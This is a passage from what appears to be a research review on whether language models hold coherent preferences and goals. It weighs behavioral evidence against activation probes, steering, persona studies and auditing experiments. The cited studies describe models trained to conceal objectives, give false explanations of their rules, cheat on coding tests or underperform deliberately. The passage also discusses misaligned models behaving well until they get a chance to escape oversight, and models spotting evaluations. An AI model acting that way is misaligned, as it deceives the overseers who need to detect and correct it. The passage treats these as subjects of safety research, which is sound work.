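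For each question, they gave Gemma 3 27B both answers in turn, as if the model had just given them, and recorded the activations at the word "yes" or "no". This shows how the model represents the wrong answer as well as the right one. They fitted a linear probe to 90% of the generic questions and summarized its readings as a margin:

margin = Σ [score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer]

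The sum covers all the questions in a set. In a made-up case, if the probe scores "no" at 3 and "yes" at −2 for the question about sound, the question adds 5 to the margin. If "no" scores −1 and "yes" scores 2 later in the conversation, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe ranks false answers above true ones. Shifting both answers' scores equally doesn't change the margin, which matters because all the scores drifted toward the non-factual side in one of the conversations.

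The first probe, which reversed on opposite day, was trained only on questions with no preceding text. A similar direction for ethical answers also reversed, and Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern with more noise. For the refitted probe, the team added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set and kept the true labels. A direction that followed only the expected answer would fit those examples badly.

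### Consciousness and chakras

They then pasted finished conversations into Gemma's context as though Gemma had taken part in them. One came from a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras (energy centers in some Indian traditions) and eventually describes itself as a god. They included the second because the right answers there are less open to dispute than answers about consciousness.

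On generic questions, the refitted direction kept a fairly steady positive margin through both conversations. On questions about the topic, the margin went negative. Gemma's answers changed too:

| Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on | Nothing before the question | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
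| What kind of system it is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Here the direction changed along with the behavior, even though the team had designed it to be robust. The activations therefore showed no sign of a steady belief underneath the changed answers, though another direction might still represent one. The change also extended beyond the topic of the conversation. After calling itself a god in one conversation, Gemma got worse at answering questions about what it is.

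### What causes the reversal

A replayed conversation contains words Gemma never produced, so the team also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's lines only where Gemma's replies required it. The margin reversed in much the same way, so it makes little difference whether the model wrote its side of the conversation.

They also used a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma alternated between sides. Persuasion doesn't easily explain this, since a persuaded model wouldn't change its beliefs every other turn. A single added exchange could also undo part of the change. In the one added to the end of the chakras conversation, the user announced an evaluation and the model's scripted reply criticized its earlier claims. The margin then moved back considerably, though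 not above zero.

Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. The team replaced the conversation with a request for science fiction and a long story in reply. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the margin, while one about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed it more.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role-play, in which the model's representations change to fit the part it is playing. The argument experiment supports this interpretation best. The stories are a looser comparison because they are openly fictional and a narrator, rather than the model, makes the claims. Either difference could affect the results. The team tested only a few conversations, since each needs its own questions, and didn't identify the mechanism.

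The effect of steering can also reverse after some conversations. This experiment used a separate direction, fitted at the token just before the answer to predict whether Gemma would say yes. With nothing before the question, adding this direction made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, it made "no" more likely, while after the consciousness conversation it had roughly the same effect as with nothing before the question. A developer who tested the intervention in only one of these long conversations would have learned little about its effect in the other.

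### Larger models change more

The reversal was strong in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, similar but somewhat weaker in the 12B version, and almost absent in the 4B version. Lampinen and colleagues say they can't tell whether this difference comes from size itself or from the small model's weaker handling of long contexts.

This complicates the idea that larger models are more coherent internally. Mazeika and colleagues found that probes predict utilities better in larger models, but they applied the probes to one outcome at a time, with no preceding conversation. Both results can hold, because a larger model may encode its evaluations more cleanly across topics in any one setting and also rearrange them more thoroughly when the setting changes.

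The small model's stability is weak evidence of coherence, because its activations would also change little if it barely processed the conversation. Three sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend, but the limited evidence here suggests that coherence across contexts falls with scale. Anyone who claims that coherence grows with scale therefore needs to specify whether they mean coherence across topics or across contexts.

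### A result that seems to disagree

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that role-play barely changes a model's representation of truth. They had Llama 3.3 70B play fifteen historical characters, including Darwin, and applied a truth probe to claims that are false today but that the character would have accepted, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. When a prompt described the character, the model identified as that character every time, but the probe still scored the claims close to other falsehoods.

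Further training on in-character answers moved the claims only 0.05 of the way from the probe's average score for false statements to its average for true ones. When a tester objected that many experts disagree, the retrained model stood by the claims 14% of the time. A more intensive method, Open Character Training, moved them 0.12 of the way and raised that rate to 62%. Emergent misalignment caused the largest shift on the probe. After training on bad medical advice, falsehoods that denied or praised historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way.

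The disagreement more likely comes from the prompts than from where each team read the activations. Gemma's scripts had it make claims about the topic of the questions for several turns, whereas the Darwin prompt only described a character. Sturgeon and colleagues put each claim in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own yes or no, but Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results when they repeated their scoring with the claims in the model's turn. The two probes were also trained on different material, one on plain statements and the other on answers to questions. Neither study separates these possibilities.

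### Whose coherence?

A reversal is a contradiction if the beliefs or preferences belong to Gemma's weights, but not if they belong to the characters Gemma plays. In that case, the two sides of the argument about consciousness are two characters who disagree, which isn't incoherent.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes several candidates for the entity, if any, that we should regard as a mind when we talk to a language model. (Beckmann and Butlin also worked on the preference-vector study, which they cite as evidence.) One candidate is the model itself, meaning its architecture and weights. Another is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. They add two of their own based on personas, which they define as stable, recognizable sets of dispositions that make sense as a character. The instance-persona is the stretch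 of one conversation during which a given persona is active. The model-persona is the machinery in the weights that produces that persona wherever it appears.

Their question is about minds, and they don't claim to settle it. The same list is useful for the narrower question of where to look for a stable set of preferences.

### The weights

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as the relevant individual partly because the same weights behave so differently in different contexts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. The researchers wrote a user message in which a coin toss decides whether the model will calculate a dice probability or plan the poisoning of a city's water, and they cut the message off just before the result. The model then continued the user's sentence, so it was not speaking as the assistant. Claude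 Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads", which led to the harmless task, a probability of 88%, and "tails" 1%. The pattern held across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. The base model Claude was trained from usually stayed near even odds.

So training the assistant changed what the model predicts even when someone else is talking. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network itself may have acquired the assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the assistant would prefer, or the assistant's traits may show up in all the text the model produces. Apart from this effect, Claude behaves much like a base model outside the chat format. Given only a request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as part of a code notebook and wrote the rest of the file. This behavior gives only weak support to the idea that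 the network itself has settled preferences. Gilg and colleagues found that a probe trained on the assistant partly carried over to other personas, but they also found no clear sign of a preference shared by all the personas.

### One conversation

The parts of a conversation are connected by more than the visible text, because the model can store information at earlier tokens and use it at later ones. Beckmann and Butlin argue that some of this information resembles intention. Before Claude began the second line of a rhyming couplet, its activations already represented the word "rabbit", and it used them at later tokens to end the line with that word.

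They also ran an experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that leads the model to claim it is conscious. Without changing the text, they edited the stored information from the model's past replies, moving it about 15% toward the ordinary assistant. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. The character a model takes on apparently depends partly on its own earlier activations. They tested only one conversation with one model and call the result preliminary.

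This shows continuity but not agreement, since the model began the conversation as a cautious assistant and ended it in the role of a ghost. Long working sessions can also pull a model out of character. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured this drift in coding sessions across 23 models from 10 organizations and found that it varied widely, even among one company's models. Compacting the context, which replaces the earlier session with a shorter version, didn't reliably reset the drift, so it may persist through the text as well as through stored activations. Two conversations with the same model can also differ from the start. Sampled reasoning accounted for about half the variance in the probabilities that Smolin and Wilder's models stated.

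### A persona

Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model, in which a language model's initial training teaches it to simulate the many kinds of people and characters who appear in text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who slips security holes into code unasked is probably malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. If the user asks for insecure code, the same answer shows only that the Assistant follows instructions, and the broad misalignment doesn't appear.

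Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, provide the most direct evidence from activations. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. In all three models, the direction that accounted for the most variation had bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other, with the default assistant close to the consultants. The paper defines the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average over the roles.

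Steering the models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to fully adopt a role. For example, Qwen, prompted to be an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Running Gemma's answers through its base version gave nearly the same directions, so the arrangement of characters in the model's representations seems to predate assistant training, as the persona selection model predicts.

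They also showed that the assistant can slip. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant's end while helping with code or writing, and drifted away in therapy-like talks and in discussions about the nature of AI. To counter this, the researchers set a floor τ for the activations' position along the axis:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum allowed value of h along v. With v = (1, 0) and τ = 2, activations of (0.5, 7) become (2, 7), while (3, 7) stays the same. Applying this floor at several layers cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

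Beckmann and Butlin count a persona as distinct only if it corresponds to a region of activation space that models tend to enter and are hard to move out of, so an axis alone is not enough. Their best candidate is the assistant, followed by the "evil" persona seen in emergent misalignment. They report that another team found it hard to steer a model back once a conversation had made it misaligned.

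Lu, Gallagher and colleagues have weaker evidence than they suggest that models tend to stay in the assistant region. They found that the user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variation. The messages depend on what came before, so this doesn't rule out a pull toward the assistant, but it suggests that the model isn't strongly held in any one region. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of illegal stock tips. After several ordinary how-to questions, it drifted back toward the assistant and refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts. Either a pull toward the assistant or the ordinary questions themselves could explain this.

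### Incoherence, or one mechanism for several characters

The charge of incoherence is fair, because a direction that marks true answers in one conversation and false answers in the next fails the context test for representational coherence.

The reply is that the mechanism stays the same and only the character changes. A chess program playing both sides may score a position at +3 for White and −3 for Black without being inconsistent. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that personas similarly share most of a model's circuitry, with a few directions determining which persona is active. This fits both the steady margins on generic facts, about which the god and the assistant presumably agree, and the swings in the argument about consciousness.

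This explanation doesn't fit every case. If one mechanism served every character, someone who knew the character should be able to predict the effect of steering. But the effect reversed after the conversation about chakras and not after the one about consciousness, though in both the model had accepted claims it would normally reject. Some contradictions also happen too quickly for a change of character to be a plausible cause. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, answered that this was incorrect, then apologized and said it was true. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying and failing to combine two traits of the Assistant, a habit of answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions and a good knowledge of arithmetic. That may be right, but if every contradiction can be explained as either a new character or a failed attempt to play the same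 one, no contradiction could count as evidence against the theory.

To avoid this, researchers would have to identify the active persona before looking at the behavior it is meant to explain. The Assistant Axis only partly does this, because it measures a character's distance from the assistant but not what the character wants. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, though a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

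I would accept the reply as a defense of the mechanism, but not of the preferences. On this reading, the claim "Gemma prefers harmless tasks" is incomplete, and it becomes testable once it includes "as the assistant".

Even a complete account of each persona could miss deception that comes from switching between them. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to have Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, neither character says anything it believes to be false, but the user is still deceived.

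## Studies that compare behavior and internals in the same model

Many comparisons so far pair one team's behavioral results with another team's activation data, often from different models. A fair comparison needs both kinds of evidence from the same model doing the same task, along with a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. A researcher can then check which kind of evidence comes closer to that answer.

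### A model finding its way across a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move an agent across a square grid to a goal, one step at a time. They gave the model the whole grid as text and instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from no walls to a full maze. A standard search algorithm can find the shortest path on any such grid, so the team could score each move by whether it was on a shortest path.

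The model made the right move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. All of its moves were right on grids without walls, but only 66.6% were right in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. By behavioral standards the model is a coherent agent, since its moves depended on the problem and not on how the grid was presented.

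The model was less consistent around objects that looked like goals. When Arghal and colleagues added a locked door and a key, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt also explained how keys open doors, which may have been enough to draw the model to the key.

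### Decoding a map of the grid

To find out how the model represented the grid, the team recorded activations at the last three tokens before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict whether a given square contained the agent, the goal, a wall, or open space, or lay outside the grid. The probe took the activations and the square's row and column as input, so running it on every square produced a map. A small neural network probe labeled about 70% of the squares correctly. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

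Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. But the linear probe's design could explain its failure. For each label, it computes

score = w·x + p·row + q·column + b

where x is the activations. Moving from one square to another changes only the row and column terms, and it changes them by the same amount in every grid. So the probe has almost no way to express that the goal is at the top left of one grid and the bottom right of another, even if the activations record this perfectly. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

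The neural network's map is imprecise. It labeled the goal's square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it often labeled neighboring squares as the goal too and was poor at locating walls. Its single best estimate of the agent's or the goal's position was off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids.

### Wrong moves that are right on the map

Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's wrong moves would be right on the decoded map. If the goal is three squares to the left of the agent, in the same row, with no walls nearby, the only right move is left. If the decoded map puts the goal one row higher, moving left and moving up are both right on the map. A model that moves up is then wrong on the true grid but right on the map, while one that moves down is wrong on both. The team's recovery rate is the share of wrong moves that are right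 on the map.

The average recovery rate was 57.9%, ranging from 37.4% in full mazes to 88.4% on grids with few walls. The team infers that many of the failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. An agent that heads steadily for the wrong square looks erratic to an observer who knows where the goal is.

The 57.9% probably overstates how often this happens. One or two of the four possible moves are usually right on any map, so even a map of an unrelated grid would match some of the wrong moves by chance. The team doesn't report how many. Their figures for the five grid sizes also imply that about 13% of all moves were right only on the true grid, compared with about 8% that were right only on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the errors in the map came from the probe and not the model.

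The map predicted moves better when the team allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal. But each extra position adds another way for a move to count as correct, so some improvement was guaranteed.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probe reads. After the model had reasoned about its move, the decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. A separate decoder, trained to predict the model's next ten moves, got better at predicting the first move (from 41.5% to 66.5%) but worse at sequences of five or more moves. The model may discard information about the map and its later moves as it chooses the next one.

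The team tested whether the map affects the model's move by patching in activations from a run where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's text is much like showing it a different grid, so this result is weak evidence about the map's role.

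The main limit for studying misalignment is that the goal came from the prompt. The method can help distinguish a mistaken belief from a missing goal when the researcher already knows the goal, but it doesn't test whether a model has goals that nobody gave it.

### Answers a model recognizes but never gives

Factual questions allow a closer comparison, because a researcher can score the same candidate answers from the outputs and from the activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this with about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it hadn't come up, and measured

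K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

In one study, researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. They compared two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with four wrong ones ("BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis"). The model had written all of these except "Volvo Buses", which the researchers added because it never appeared in 1,000 samples. They measured K, the fraction of the eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer ranked higher. When they ranked the answers by how likely the model was to write them, "BMW" came first at 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" last at almost zero, so K was 3/8. They also asked the model whether each answer was correct, and ranking by the probability of the word "True" raised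 K to 5/8. A linear probe on the model's activations ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so K was 1.

The probe's K was higher than that of the best score based on outputs in all twelve combinations of model and question type. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Meta's Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe was trained on other questions, so it couldn't have memorized these answers.

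This is good evidence that activations can contain information that a model's answers don't reveal, however often a tester repeats the question. But picking the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because this method can't select an answer that the model never wrote.

### An answer lost at the last step

The size of the gap between a model's behavior and its internals depends on what counts as behavior. A chat user sees only the answer, but a developer can often see the probability of each possible next token. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered yes every time, but a linear probe on its activations ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with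 a score of 0.964, where guessing gives 0.5.

Most of that information had also reached the output. The model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" was enough on its own to separate valid from invalid conclusions at 0.887. The model still always answered yes because this margin was always positive. For example, if two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5 and two invalid ones have margins of 4 and 3, the model says yes to all four. Subtracting 4.5 from each margin makes all four answers right. On the real data, subtracting a constant fitted on other problems raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well.

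Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That goes further than their experiment supports, at least for the work of Gekhman and colleagues. K depends only on the order of the scores, and subtracting the same number from all of them leaves the order unchanged, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the gap in K. The more relevant result is that the probe's ranking beat the margin's by 0.076 for the smallest model but by only 0.008 for an 8-billion-parameter one, where internals added almost nothing. The tasks probably matter too, since a logic problem contains everything needed to answer it, while naming the maker of a bus requires recalling an obscure fact.

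*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), a study of analogies, also found that the gap between probing and prompting depends on the task. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 0.93 out of 1 at finding passages with parallel rhetorical structure, while prompting the same model scored 0.18. On analogies between stories, both methods scored about 0.35. The stronger models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus scored about 0.9 on the rhetorical task from prompts alone.

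### Finding a planted objective

In all these studies, the researchers knew the right answers. Nobody has known answers to check against for a model's preferences. One way to create a known answer is to deliberately train an objective into a model, then test whether an auditor can find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to please reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues note that the auditors had several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, and that inspecting the autoencoders' features helped to reveal the objective. Because the result came from a mixture of methods, it can't show how much any one of them contributed.

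*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing methods by having an AI investigator repeat each audit with different tools. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached to the model. They taught each behavior in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or with documents that described it, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, which gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and any correct guess counted as a success.

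With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools needed only the model's outputs:

- Having the model continue a text outside the chat format brought success to 58.0%.
- Having it write the user's next message brought success to 53.2%.
- Writing the start of its reply and letting it finish brought success to 51.6%.

These tools worked only when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with chat.

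The five tools that used internals helped clearly in just one of the four training conditions:

| How the model learned the behavior | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of the internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | Change of less than 1 point |
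| Documents describing it | Training that also penalized confessions | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Training that also penalized confessions | Down 3.8 points |

Even where internal tools helped, prompting often worked just as well. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one such model, the investigator found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With each of two prompting tools, it found the behavior in 15. Other models only praised Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the investigator find this. When the investigator had these models write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator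 found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another.

Part of the shortfall comes from the investigator, Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests, and its sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of such problems. The investigator saw these features but still asked generic questions about puzzles. A stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence. Prompting can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

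*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a method between behavioral and internal evidence, in which models are trained to report behaviors they have learned. The method succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method based on internals. Its lead over prompting may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best prompting tool.

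### Why planted behavior is easy to see

Planted objectives may also make internal tools look more effective than they are. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Would this change your answer?* that narrow training leaves a trace that appears even in unrelated conversations. If a model trained to guard a secret word represents that word in its activations at the start of every reply, an auditor only has to look for a concept that the conversation doesn't explain. A behavior that arises in ordinary training may leave no such trace.

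Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects how well internal tools work. They used seven methods to give small models a harmless quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely. Models were often among the hardest to read if their original training data had been altered to include the quirk, or if they had learned it by imitating the outputs of a model that already had it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that measures of how realistically a model was trained correlate with how easy it is to audit, though it didn't show that one causes the other.

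Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behavior that nobody had planted. They used an AI agent to look for it in models' replies, mostly to real user messages, and then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 replies when two parameters were called "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". The team then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behavior. Three tools for reading activations, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, didn't improve its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behavior. But when the team checked the output of the third tool, which describes activations in plain language, they found a statement that one caused the other for only 0.6%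 of the edits that changed the behavior.

This test favors behavioral evidence by design, because it includes only behaviors whose cause can be found by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that failure on these easier cases is a bad sign for cases that editing the prompt can't settle.

### When a model's explanation is false

Internals should be most useful when a model can't be trusted to explain itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* with 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each trained to follow a hidden rule, such as approving a risky request only when logging is off and oversight is low. They trained some copies to explain their real rule, some to give a false one, and some to answer without explaining. An AI auditor saw ten of a copy's decisions, in some cases with one extra source of information, and had to predict the copy's other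 decisions.

| Accuracy of the auditor's predictions | True explanation | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| With the model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| With the best internal tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

The model's own explanation was the best source when it was true, but worse than no explanation when it was false. The best internal tool, which estimates how much each part of the input changed the decision, helped in all three conditions. Sparse autoencoders and the other tools that mostly describe what the model represents were no better than the ten decisions alone.

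To find out why, Zhong and colleagues checked what each tool's scores depended on. Whether a field was part of the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in the best tool's scores, but at most 2.3% for the tools that describe representations. Those tools' scores depended mainly on which field was being scored, such as a car's price or color, whether or not the model used it. Probes for preferences have the same problem when they detect a task's topic instead of how the model evaluates the task.

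The copies with false explanations are the closest comparison to a model that hides its objective. For those copies, internals improved the auditor's accuracy by less than four points, and the rules depended on at most four fields.

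## What an inner misalignment would act on

The auditors in these experiments were looking for rules and habits that researchers had put in the models. A developer worried about inner misalignment doesn't know whether the model has an objective of its own. Which evidence to trust depends partly on whether such an objective would be something in the network that steers the model's decisions or a pattern in the decisions themselves.

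### Arguments for looking inside

Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-objective as one that the system represents internally and uses to guide a search, so finding one requires examining the system's internals. But the definition doesn't imply that any language model has a mesa-objective or that a linear probe could find one, and no direction described so far meets the definition. The preference vector tracks how favorably Gemma treats a task, but nobody has shown that Gemma searches for plans that score highest along it. GPT-OSS-20B's map of the grid included a goal, but the goal came from the prompt. The toxic persona feature corresponds to a kind of character rather than an aim.

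Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that someone holds without using them, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, active attitudes would be in the activations and unused ones in the weights. If a model had an objective that became active only when it had a chance to pursue it, its activations on ordinary prompts might contain no trace of that objective.

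Another argument for examining internals is that good behavior fits many objectives, including some that make behaving well useful only for now. Arghal and colleagues point out that a model with a misaligned goal could act as its developers want, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever that served the goal. For example, a tester would see the same answers from a model that wants to help its users and from one that wants to run on as many computers as possible and expects the most helpful model to get the widest release.

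The results so far support part of this argument. The toxic persona feature revealed changes that the main misalignment test missed, though other behavioral tests caught the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. AuditBench's best tools used only the models' outputs, but those models still showed their trained behavior in relevant conversations. A model that behaved well throughout testing would be harder to catch, as the deliberately underperforming models were in the other auditing game.

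### What observation can't settle

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an observer who knows what an AI wants and has seen its past behavior still cannot always predict its next choice. They assume that the AI has an internal model of the world, that it takes whichever action the model predicts will work best, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the setting where the observer watched the AI.

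In their example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B. B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the AI prescribes B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. It is under control in 40% of patients, and in that group B works for everyone and A for half. The hospital then begins treating people who all take a second drug that controls their blood pressure. Nobody has seen how well either treatment works for the other 60% of patients when their blood pressure is under control.

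Two models of the world can make the same predictions for every past observation but different predictions for those patients. Under one, B would now work for 80% of all patients and A for 20%, so the AI would keep prescribing B. Under the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%, so the AI would switch to A.

The possible range follows from simple arithmetic. Among patients whose blood pressure was already under control, B's successes amount to 40% of all patients and A's to 20%, a lead of 20 points. The unseen 60% could all favor A or all favor B, so B's overall lead could be anywhere from 20 − 60 = −40 points to 20 + 60 = 80 points. In this simple case, an observer can rule out A only if

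P(z and B works) − P(z and A works) > 1 − P(z)

where z is the condition that the change imposes on everyone, and P(z) is the share of patients who were already in it. Here 0.2 is less than 0.6, so the observer can't rule out A. If 90% of patients had already had their blood pressure under control, the same 20-point lead would have been enough. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI knows something has changed but not how, past behavior can't rule out any choice.

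In these calculations, the observer knows that the AI wants patients to recover. With an inner misalignment, the observer would no longer know this. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has adopted its own measure of health, by which at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the intended measure are also healthy. By the AI's own measure, B's lead could be anywhere from −64 to 82 points. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two measures are related, the range is −100 to 100, and past behavior provides no information about the choice.

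These limits are less severe for testers, who can create new situations instead of waiting for them. Bellot and colleagues prove that watching an AI in several environments narrows the range. Arghal and colleagues cite a result that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions that language models are unlikely to meet, such as perfectly optimal behavior.

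The situations that matter most, such as a real chance to escape oversight, are also the hardest to stage convincingly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*) asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK, a benchmark for lying, looked like prompts they would see in real use. The larger and newer models mostly said no, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Being asked may have made the models suspicious, but a model with something to hide could consider the same question unprompted.

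This doesn't prove that activations would work better. Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the observer not knowing the AI's internal mechanisms, and they show that even partial knowledge can narrow the range. But a reading from activations helps only if it means the same thing in the new situation. The probe trained on Qwen's assistant persona gave almost no information about Qwen's preferences after Qwen was retrained as a sadist.

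### Arguments for judging by actions

A model causes harm through its behavior, so an internal state that never affects an output can't sabotage a project or deceive a user. Developers therefore need to predict a model's future behavior, but past behavior isn't always the best predictor, as with the medical AI whose record was good until its patients changed.

A related argument is that a direction the model doesn't use isn't a goal, however accurately it predicts. Strong evidence supports this. The preference probe read Qwen-3.5-122B's utilities accurately, but steering hardly changed the model's choices, and deleting the vector from Gemma left nearly all of its choices unchanged. In contrast, removing the direction for emergent misalignment also removed most of the misbehavior. The argument is a good reason to distrust a probe's accuracy as evidence of a goal, but not a reason to avoid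 studying a model's internals, since researchers learned all of this by changing activations rather than by watching ordinary behavior.

The third argument is that a dangerous aim would have to produce consistent action. The forum post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* claims that an AI that can complete long tasks must keep steering toward the same outcome when unexpected obstacles arise. A chess program that wins no matter what its opponent does acts as though it wants checkmate. If this is right, a model too erratic to keep an aim could not carry out a long harmful plan.

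However, the aim a system pursues may not be the model's own. Suppose a program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step toward a user's goal and carries out each answer. The combined system would be persistent, but its goal would change as soon as the user typed a new one. A model with a persistent aim can also behave well for a long time while it waits for an opportunity. Hägele and colleagues found that the errors of mid-2025 models became less consistent the longer the models worked. That is mildly reassuring about those models, but the researchers set all the goals, so the result is weak evidence of how steadily a model would pursue a goal of its own.

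### Goals as whatever predicts behavior

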